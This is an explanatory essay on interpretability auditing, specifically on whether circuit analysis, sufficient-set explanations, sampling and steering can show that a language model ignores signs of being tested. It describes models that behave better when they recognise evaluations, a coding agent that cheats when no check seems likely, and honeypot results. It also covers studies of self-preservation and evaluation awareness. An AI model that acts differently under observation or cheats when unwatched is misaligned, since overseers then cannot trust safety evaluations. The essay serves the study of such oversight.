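In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no errors. Some of these contain others, so fewer than 85 are minimal.

Knowing which parts form a circuit is also not enough to determine what they compute. A network can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and each version needs different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues listed every way to read the neurons in a circuit as logic gates that fit their activity, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that respond to interventions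 as each algorithm predicts. Both algorithms fit the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto its neurons.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

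Méloux and colleagues note that having many explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. They doubt that preferring the sparsest circuit would solve the problem, because it would mean rejecting an entirely different explanation just because it has one more component. An auditor who claims that a model does not use H_D still needs to know about the other circuits.

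### Circuits that change with the data

Details that seem irrelevant to a task can also change which circuit a search finds. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on the name task in GPT-2 and varied only the order in which it tried the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged about 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them. A second method, which estimates each edge's importance, gave different circuits when the researchers changed only the names in the sentences.

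Some of the variety also comes from requiring circuits to reproduce very little of what the model does. With a third method, two circuits shared as little as 6% of their combined edges when the search scored only the answer. The lowest overlap was 34% when the circuit had to match the model's predictions for every possible next token.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, cite earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that a common method found. Their remedy works with any search method. They delete random examples from the dataset, run the search on what is left, and repeat this many times. A component is certified as in the circuit if it appears in more than a chosen share τ of the runs, and certified as out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves it out. With high confidence, the certified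 decisions stay the same after up to r changes to the dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down,

and p is the chance of deleting each example. For example, with p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, a certified decision survives any five additions, deletions or substitutions.

In GPT-2, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. But a stable circuit may not be the only one. If a search on the symmetric network always tests removing H_D first, every run returns {H_A}, and the method certifies that H_D is not in the circuit. If the runs are evenly split between {H_A} and {H_D}, the method abstains on both. An auditor should therefore look at the components on which the method abstained, since some may be substitutes for one another.

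A single circuit can also hide the differences between mechanisms by combining them. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. A circuit with a faithfulness score of 1 matches the full model, and one with a score of 0 does no better than an empty circuit.

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
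|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit works on both tasks, but mostly because it contains parts of both separate circuits. Only 28% of its edges belong to both circuits, and 70% belong to just one. If an auditor's dataset mixes requests that a model refuses because they seem harmful with requests that it refuses because they look like tests, a faithful circuit could also contain both routes without showing that they are separate.

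### Two mechanisms or two descriptions

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms for the name task, all active in normal operation, unlike backups that switch on after damage. After finding one circuit for the task, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit chose the right name every time.

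Their own complement check casts doubt on this. When they removed the first circuit's edges from GPT-2, its accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. If the circuits were independent routes, like H_A and H_D, the second should have kept the model working. Each circuit is sufficient when everything else is set to zero, but that does not show that either works independently in the intact model.

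*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers another interpretation: different circuits can be different descriptions of the same computation. The paper studies a copying task in which a model reads a sequence such as "A B C D", sees "A B C" again later, and has to predict "D". Its researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words for some circuits and rarer words for others. The circuits had different edges, but three tests found no sign of different computations:

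- Edges found only with one group of words also helped with the other groups.
- In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- Internal activity from a run on one group of words could replace the activity from a run on another.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in those six. The researchers suggest that many edges in the copying circuits are individually dispensable, so small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps.

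This explanation does not cover every case. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of circuits. The two circuits in each pair were found on different versions of the same task, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other's version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in seven pairs neither did, which is good evidence of different mechanisms.

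If one circuit also works on the other's inputs, that is weaker evidence that the two are a single mechanism. {H_A} and {H_D} are separate routes, yet both work on every request that has both features. To tell them apart, an auditor needs requests with only one of the features. If no such requests are available, two interventions can help. The table shows the results to expect if two circuits share a core that produces the behavior, if they are separate routes, or if each is a sample of many small contributions, such as 100 parts of which any 20 are enough.

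| Intervention | Shared core | Two separate routes | Many small contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the parts that both circuits share | works | fails | fails |
| Remove from the full model all parts found in only one of the two circuits | works | fails | works |

The copying circuits fit the first column, at least on the first intervention, and the name circuits seem to fit it too. Chen and colleagues found 20 name circuits that had only 11 edges in common, but an 11-edge core was enough for over 90% accuracy. Three of the core's edges, which form a path through a single attention head, were enough for 86.7%.

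However, this head is one of the two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the score of whichever name they attend to. The three-edge circuit gives the head no information about where to attend, so it probably attends to all words about equally. It would then lower the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", because "John" appears twice. That would be enough to choose the right name when everything else is zero, but in the intact model the same head lowers the right name's score.

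## What would justify saying that a model does not use a dangerous feature

An auditor who has the explanation {A}, or a faithful circuit that contains H_A but not H_D, may want to go one step further and report that the model does not use signs of testing. That step is an argument from omission. It has three premises:

1. S is a sufficient set for the model's output on this input.
2. S is minimal.
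3. The dangerous feature D is not in S.

The conclusion is that the model does not use D. In the running example, all three premises are true of {A}, but the conclusion is false, since the model refuses some requests only because they look like tests.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. Premise 2 doesn't help, because minimality concerns only the features in S. Premises 1 and 3 support the weaker conclusion that, under the strict rule, changing D alone would not have changed this output. The auditor could have learned that from one extra run of the model. If the explainer used a mask, even the weaker conclusion holds only for the stand-in value.

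Concluding that D is irrelevant to this output requires a further premise, that no other minimal sufficient set contains D. If that premise is true on every input, the model ignores D altogether. Both premises are much harder to establish than the original three, and whether the auditor needs them depends on what "use" means.

### Five meanings of "uses D"

| Meaning | Evidence that would refute it | Safety question it answers |
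|---|---|---|
| Dependence: the output depends on D, given everything else | Changing D alone, to any other value, leaves the output the same | Would this request get a different response if it no longer looked like a test? |
| Relevance: D is in some minimal sufficient set | A proof that no minimal sufficient set contains D | Could D keep this output in place if other features changed? |
| Action: D helped to produce the output on this run | Interventions inside the network showing that no signal from D contributed | Why did the model do this? |
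| Backup: D would take over if another feature or component failed | Changing D still has no effect after the other feature or component is gone | Does the model's good behavior have a fallback that will disappear after release? |
| Representation: the model's internal activity carries information about D | No method can recover D from that activity | Could the model start to use D after more training? |

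On the auditor's request, the explanation {A} shows only that the model does not depend on D. D is relevant, because {D} is also sufficient, and it is a backup, because it decides the outcome once A is gone. D acted in the symmetric network but not in the switching network, and no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two.

Relevance is usually hard to check for a neural network, and a prediction usually has more than one explanation. In tests by Strobel and colleagues, 68.7% of predictions had more than one minimal actual cause.

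For input features, relevance and backup are closely related. If D is in a minimal sufficient set, the features outside that set can be changed so that whether the output stays the same depends on D. Components are different because they can fail in ways that no input would produce. Gong and colleagues showed that a backup component may look idle until such a failure.

Representation is the weakest of the five, because a model can carry information about D without acting on it. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects". Some people therefore aim for a model that behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, which the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*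 (cheema, 2026) calls evaluation invariance. Evaluation invariance is a claim about dependence, and it can be true of a model that recognizes every test.

### One input and all inputs

Suppose a coding agent cheats only if a task has no honest solution and there is no sign that anyone will check the work. Let a = 1 if an honest solution exists, d = 1 if there is no sign of a check, and f(a, d) = 1 if the agent cheats.

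| | Signs of a check (d = 0) | No signs of a check (d = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution exists (a = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| No honest solution (a = 0) | 0 | 1 |

An auditor explains a run with a = 1 and d = 1, in which the agent did not cheat. Fixing a at 1 guarantees honest work whatever d is, but fixing d at 1 does not, because a could be 0. So {a} is the only minimal sufficient set, and d is irrelevant on this input. In the case of "A or D", a full list of minimal sufficient sets would have revealed D. Here the full list contains only {a} and so omits d, even though the agent will cheat on the next impossible task that nobody seems to be checking.

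Darwiche and Hirth describe a college where the same thing happens with protected features. It admits applicants with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. Her admission has two minimal sufficient sets, {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}, and neither includes gender. But the college rejects Nancy, who has good grades and meets none of the other conditions, and admits Scott, who differs from her only in being male.

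So gender is irrelevant to Lisa's admission but decisive for Nancy's rejection. An auditor could find the bias by explaining Nancy's rejection, since gender alone is a minimal change set for it. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) uses contrastive explanations this way, to detect decisions that would change if only protected features changed.

Irrelevance does settle the matter if it holds everywhere. A feature D is irrelevant on every input exactly when f ignores D:

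- Suppose f ignores D. Then removing D from a sufficient set always leaves a sufficient set, so no minimal sufficient set on any input contains D.
- Suppose f does not ignore D. Then there are two inputs that differ only in D and have different outputs. On either one, fixing every feature except D does not fix the output, so every sufficient set contains D. Every input has at least one minimal sufficient set, so D is relevant on both.

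The proof also suggests a simpler way to test whether the model ignores D: an auditor can change D on each input and see whether the output changes, without finding any minimal sufficient sets. A network with 20 yes-or-no features has 524,288 pairs of inputs that differ only in D, and a computer can check them all. A language model has too many possible prompts to check, so the auditor has to take a sample.

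### What a clean sample supports

Suppose an auditor draws n requests at random, changes D alone in each, and finds that the output never changes. If D makes a difference on a share p of all such requests, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any p that would make the result less than 5% likely. That leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n.

For 1,000 requests the limit is about 0.3%. Getting it down to one in a million would take about three million requests.

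The calculation assumes that the requests are independent draws, so a thousand paraphrases of ten requests provide much weaker evidence than a thousand separate requests. The bound also applies only to the distribution the requests came from. In the running example, D matters only when the model fails to recognize harm, so an auditor who tests only blatantly harmful requests will never see an effect, however large the sample.

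Even a sample from the right distribution can miss the requests that matter most. Suppose the model overlooks the harm in 0.2% of requests, and D decides the outcome in all of them. A sample of 1,000 requests then has a 13.5% chance of containing none of these. The auditor's bound of 0.3% would still be correct, but D would decide the outcome in every case the audit was meant to find. It would be better to collect requests whose harm the model tends to miss and change D in those.

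Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a single run with D and a single run without it can differ, or agree, by chance. The auditor therefore has to compare how often the behavior occurs with and without D over many runs.

### Models with planted shortcuts

Models pick up features that nobody wants them to use. In one case, a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner that took the image. Researchers plant such shortcuts to test whether explanations reveal them.

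Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photos of dogs. They added a marker to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To test whether a model had learned to use the marker, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. If the model then put more than 85% of these images in the marker's class, they counted it as relying on the marker. If it moved fewer than 10% for every marker and class, they counted it as normal.

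They then tested three kinds of explanation: scores for individual pixels, scores for concepts that people can name, and rankings of the training images that most influenced a prediction. When the researchers knew which marker to look for, the pixel and concept scores could pick out the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. None of the methods reliably detected a marker that the user did not know about. Pixel scores also pointed to a marker that the model did not rely on.

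The same researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw one of the three kinds of explanation, and others saw only the predictions. None of the explanations was effective for detecting a shortcut when participants had no warning about shortcuts. Among participants who were warned, only the concept scores helped, and only when the markers were visible.

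These methods do not compute minimal sufficient sets, so the results are only indirect evidence about them. An explainer that follows the strict rule has an advantage in principle. If adding a tag to an untagged X-ray would change the model's answer, every sufficient set for that X-ray must include some pixels from the corner where the tag would go. Otherwise, a tag could appear there and change the answer. A masking method fills that corner with an average value and may never test a tag, so it can omit those pixels. The strict explainer loses this advantage if its proof lets each pixel change only slightly, as most proofs for neural networks do. Someone would also have to notice a few blank corner pixels in a set of several hundred.

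*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports a more encouraging result. It measures how much information explanations contain about whether a model relies on a shortcut, and finds a significant amount even when the shortcut is not known in advance. The two findings are compatible, because an explanation can contain information that a person does not notice.

Adebayo and colleagues established which models relied on a marker by adding the marker and counting how many outputs changed, not by using explanations. This test requires the auditor to already suspect a particular feature, as an auditor worried about signs of testing does.

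*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, November 2026) reports a test of this kind on two of Anthropic's models. The models worked in a honeypot, an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
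|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The result for Fable 5.2 is direct evidence that its behavior depends on being told about a test. But peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a few days and covered one environment, with a line chosen because it seemed the most telling. The small difference for Fable 5.1 doesn't show that the model ignores signs of testing, because it may respond to other signs, or to the same one in other environments.

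### Stand-ins and erased information

A model can ignore D and still behave as if it used D, because another feature may carry the same information. Suppose D is the name of a benchmark, E is its format, and the model refuses harmful requests only when it sees E. The format appears in 90% of test requests and 10% of real ones. An auditor who deletes the benchmark's name from every request will find no change and can correctly report that the model ignores D. But the model refuses 90% of harmful requests on tests and only 10% after release.

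This problem affects fairness audits too. In the food-assistance network that Strobel and colleagues studied, an auditor who removes the input for elderly members leaves the one for "elderly or disabled" members, which still reveals whether a household without a disabled member has an elderly one. A better test changes the feature together with everything that follows from it, as Strobel and colleagues' program does. Federal rules specify what follows from what for food assistance, but nobody has a similar list for the many ways a prompt can look like a test.

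Concept erasure is meant to deal with stand-ins inside the network by editing its internal activity so that later layers can no longer read D from it. One simple method removes the difference between the average activity with and without D, but the information can survive. Suppose two neurons are each 1 half the time and −1 half the time, whether or not the request is a test, but their values differ exactly when it is a test. Each neuron then averages 0 in both cases, so the method removes nothing, and a later layer can still detect tests by comparing the two neurons.

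When Feng and colleagues suppressed 5,000 neurons linked to mentions of testing, the mentions fell to at most 1.4% of runs. But a model might still recognize tests without mentioning them.

To look for unspoken recognition of testing in QwQ-32B, the researchers built a probe, a simple measurement of internal activity that separates text about testing from text about deployment. Given one text of each kind, it ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. The probe's score fell after the intervention, even when the text stayed the same. It also fell before the model had written any reasoning, by 1.98 when they fixed 30,000 of the selected neurons and by 1.07 when they fixed the same number of random ones. More than half of the 1.98 drop could therefore be a general effect of disturbing so many neurons.

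A lower score also doesn't show that the information is gone. Feng and colleagues point out that inferring its loss from the score assumes that the probe measures recognition correctly and that the network represents recognition along a straight line. The two neurons in the example above would violate the second assumption.

### Suppressing a model's recognition of tests

Developers also use suppression to find out whether a model's recognition of a test affects its behavior. They often do this by steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity or subtracts one from it. Feng and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4.5 as an earlier case in which steering reduced refusal. They also describe a 2026 experiment by Hua and colleagues on a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a particular problem so that they can study it. Steering made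 this model act more as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a sign of testing.

So suppression can work when researchers know the problem exists. When they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the pattern they remove may also do other things. In QwQ-32B, about half of the fall in refusals came from the suppressed neurons' direct push towards refusal. At most 39–47% could come from weaker unspoken recognition, and that figure includes the effect of any other internal changes. An auditor who attributed the whole fall to the model's use of signs of testing would overstate that use by at least a factor of two.

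The size of the intervention matters too. On a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents, fixing 1,000 neurons greatly reduced mentions of testing but hardly changed refusal. Fixing more neurons continued to reduce refusal, although mentions of testing were already close to zero. An auditor who stopped at 1,000 might have concluded that the two were unrelated.

A steering experiment can also test both suppressing and strengthening a feature. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did both in two open models to find out whether awareness of being tested was hiding self-preservation. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, suppressing awareness left the self-preservation score almost unchanged. Strengthening it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the frequency of words that indicate awareness from 0.8% to 5.2%. The lack of an effect from suppression is therefore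 weak evidence that the model doesn't use awareness, since there may have been very little awareness to suppress.

In the other model, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, suppressing awareness lowered the score from 33.2% to 22.4%, and strengthening it lowered the score to 27.0%. Since opposite interventions had the same effect, the cause is probably something other than awareness, such as general disruption or noise. The paper warns that this model's results vary a lot. Suppression did not raise scores in either model, which the paper takes as evidence that hidden self-preservation was not distorting them. That conclusion is sensible for one behavior in two models, but the experiments are not evidence that either model ignores signs of testing.

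A model can use a feature for some behaviors and not for others. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reports that suppressing internal signs of test awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. The suppression had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. From these results, a developer could say that test awareness supports some of the model's refusals, but not that the model does or doesn't use it in general.

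Later reporting has focused more on how often awareness appears to affect a choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence of awareness is weak, or awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the awareness to a concrete choice. 43% of the model's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema objects, these percentages leave out how the choices changed and by how much. A model that becomes more careful on 43% of tests would be much more worrying than one that only adds a remark about the test.

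D may also be more than one feature. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* argues that awareness takes several forms with different effects on behavior, so suppressing it overall is not a reliable target. If one form raised refusal by ten points and another lowered it by ten, suppressing both would leave the refusal rate unchanged, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

### A few reasons on a credit notice

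The notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants raise a related problem. The bank procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examined compares only notices of a fixed length, which can force the lender to leave out a reason. Suppose low income and high debt would each have been enough for a denial, but the notice has room for only one. A notice that gives low income would be true, but an applicant who then found a better-paid job and reapplied would be denied again because of the debt.

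Shanklin and colleagues argue that judging whether such an explanation is faithful depends on three choices: how to read the explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons test that claim, and how to combine the results. The notice is faithful if it means that low income was enough for the denial, but not if it means that a higher income would have led to approval. They also cite concerns that this kind of ambiguity lets companies choose explanations that are hard to contest.

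A notice that omits a protected attribute is therefore very weak evidence that the lender did not use it. A regulator can get better evidence by taking past applications, changing the attribute and any features that depend on it, and counting how many decisions change. To learn which factors the lender considered for a particular applicant, the regulator would still need to see how the lender's system calculated the result.

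### Why use is easier to show than non-use

If two inputs differ only in D and the model gives them different outputs, this proves that the model depends on D. Under the strict rule, a minimal sufficient set that contains D also proves it. One such finding is enough if the test was sound. For a language model, a sound test needs enough runs to rule out chance and a comparison with a change of similar size that is unrelated to D, such as a different extra line in the prompt or a set of random neurons.

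No single minimal sufficient set can prove the opposite. Take any model and any input x, and let S be a non-empty minimal sufficient set that does not contain D. We can construct a second model that behaves as follows:

- If every feature in S has its value from x, it gives the original output.
- Otherwise, it gives a different output if D has its value from x, and the original output if D does not.

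S is also sufficient for the second model. It is minimal, because changing any one feature in S while leaving everything else alone changes the output, and it is the only minimal sufficient set for x. Yet once a feature in S has changed, D determines what the second model does. The cheating agent is the simplest case of this construction, with S = {a}. An auditor who has only S cannot tell whether the model ignores D or is like this one, unless S is empty, which under the strict rule means that the output is the same for every input.

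### When a bounded claim is enough

One could object that this standard is impossible to meet, since nobody can prove that a large language model ignores signs of testing on every possible prompt. Developers still have to decide whether to release the model, and a limited claim is enough for some release decisions.

Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 harmful requests at random from real traffic, adds convincing signs of testing to each, and finds that this never changes whether the model refuses. With 95% confidence, those signs change the model's decision on at most about 0.3% of such requests, so they raise or lower its refusal rate on them by at most about 0.3 percentage points. This helps show whether a safety score is inflated, and it doesn't require any view about what the model represents or which component acted. It does assume that the added signs are the ones that real tests contain.

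The same figure would not reassure someone worried about a single catastrophic failure. If a model receives a million such requests a day, 0.3% is 3,000 of them. People who want harmful answers also don't choose their requests at random, and they can keep trying until they find one of the exceptions.

A bounded claim also applies only to the version of the model that the auditor tested. Feng and colleagues compared three stages in the training of OLMo 3, an openly available model. Its outputs referred to being tested about equally often after the first two stages, and much more often after the last, which used reinforcement learning. The number of neurons that respond strongly to such references also grew. An auditor who had tested the model before the last stage would have needed to repeat the tests.
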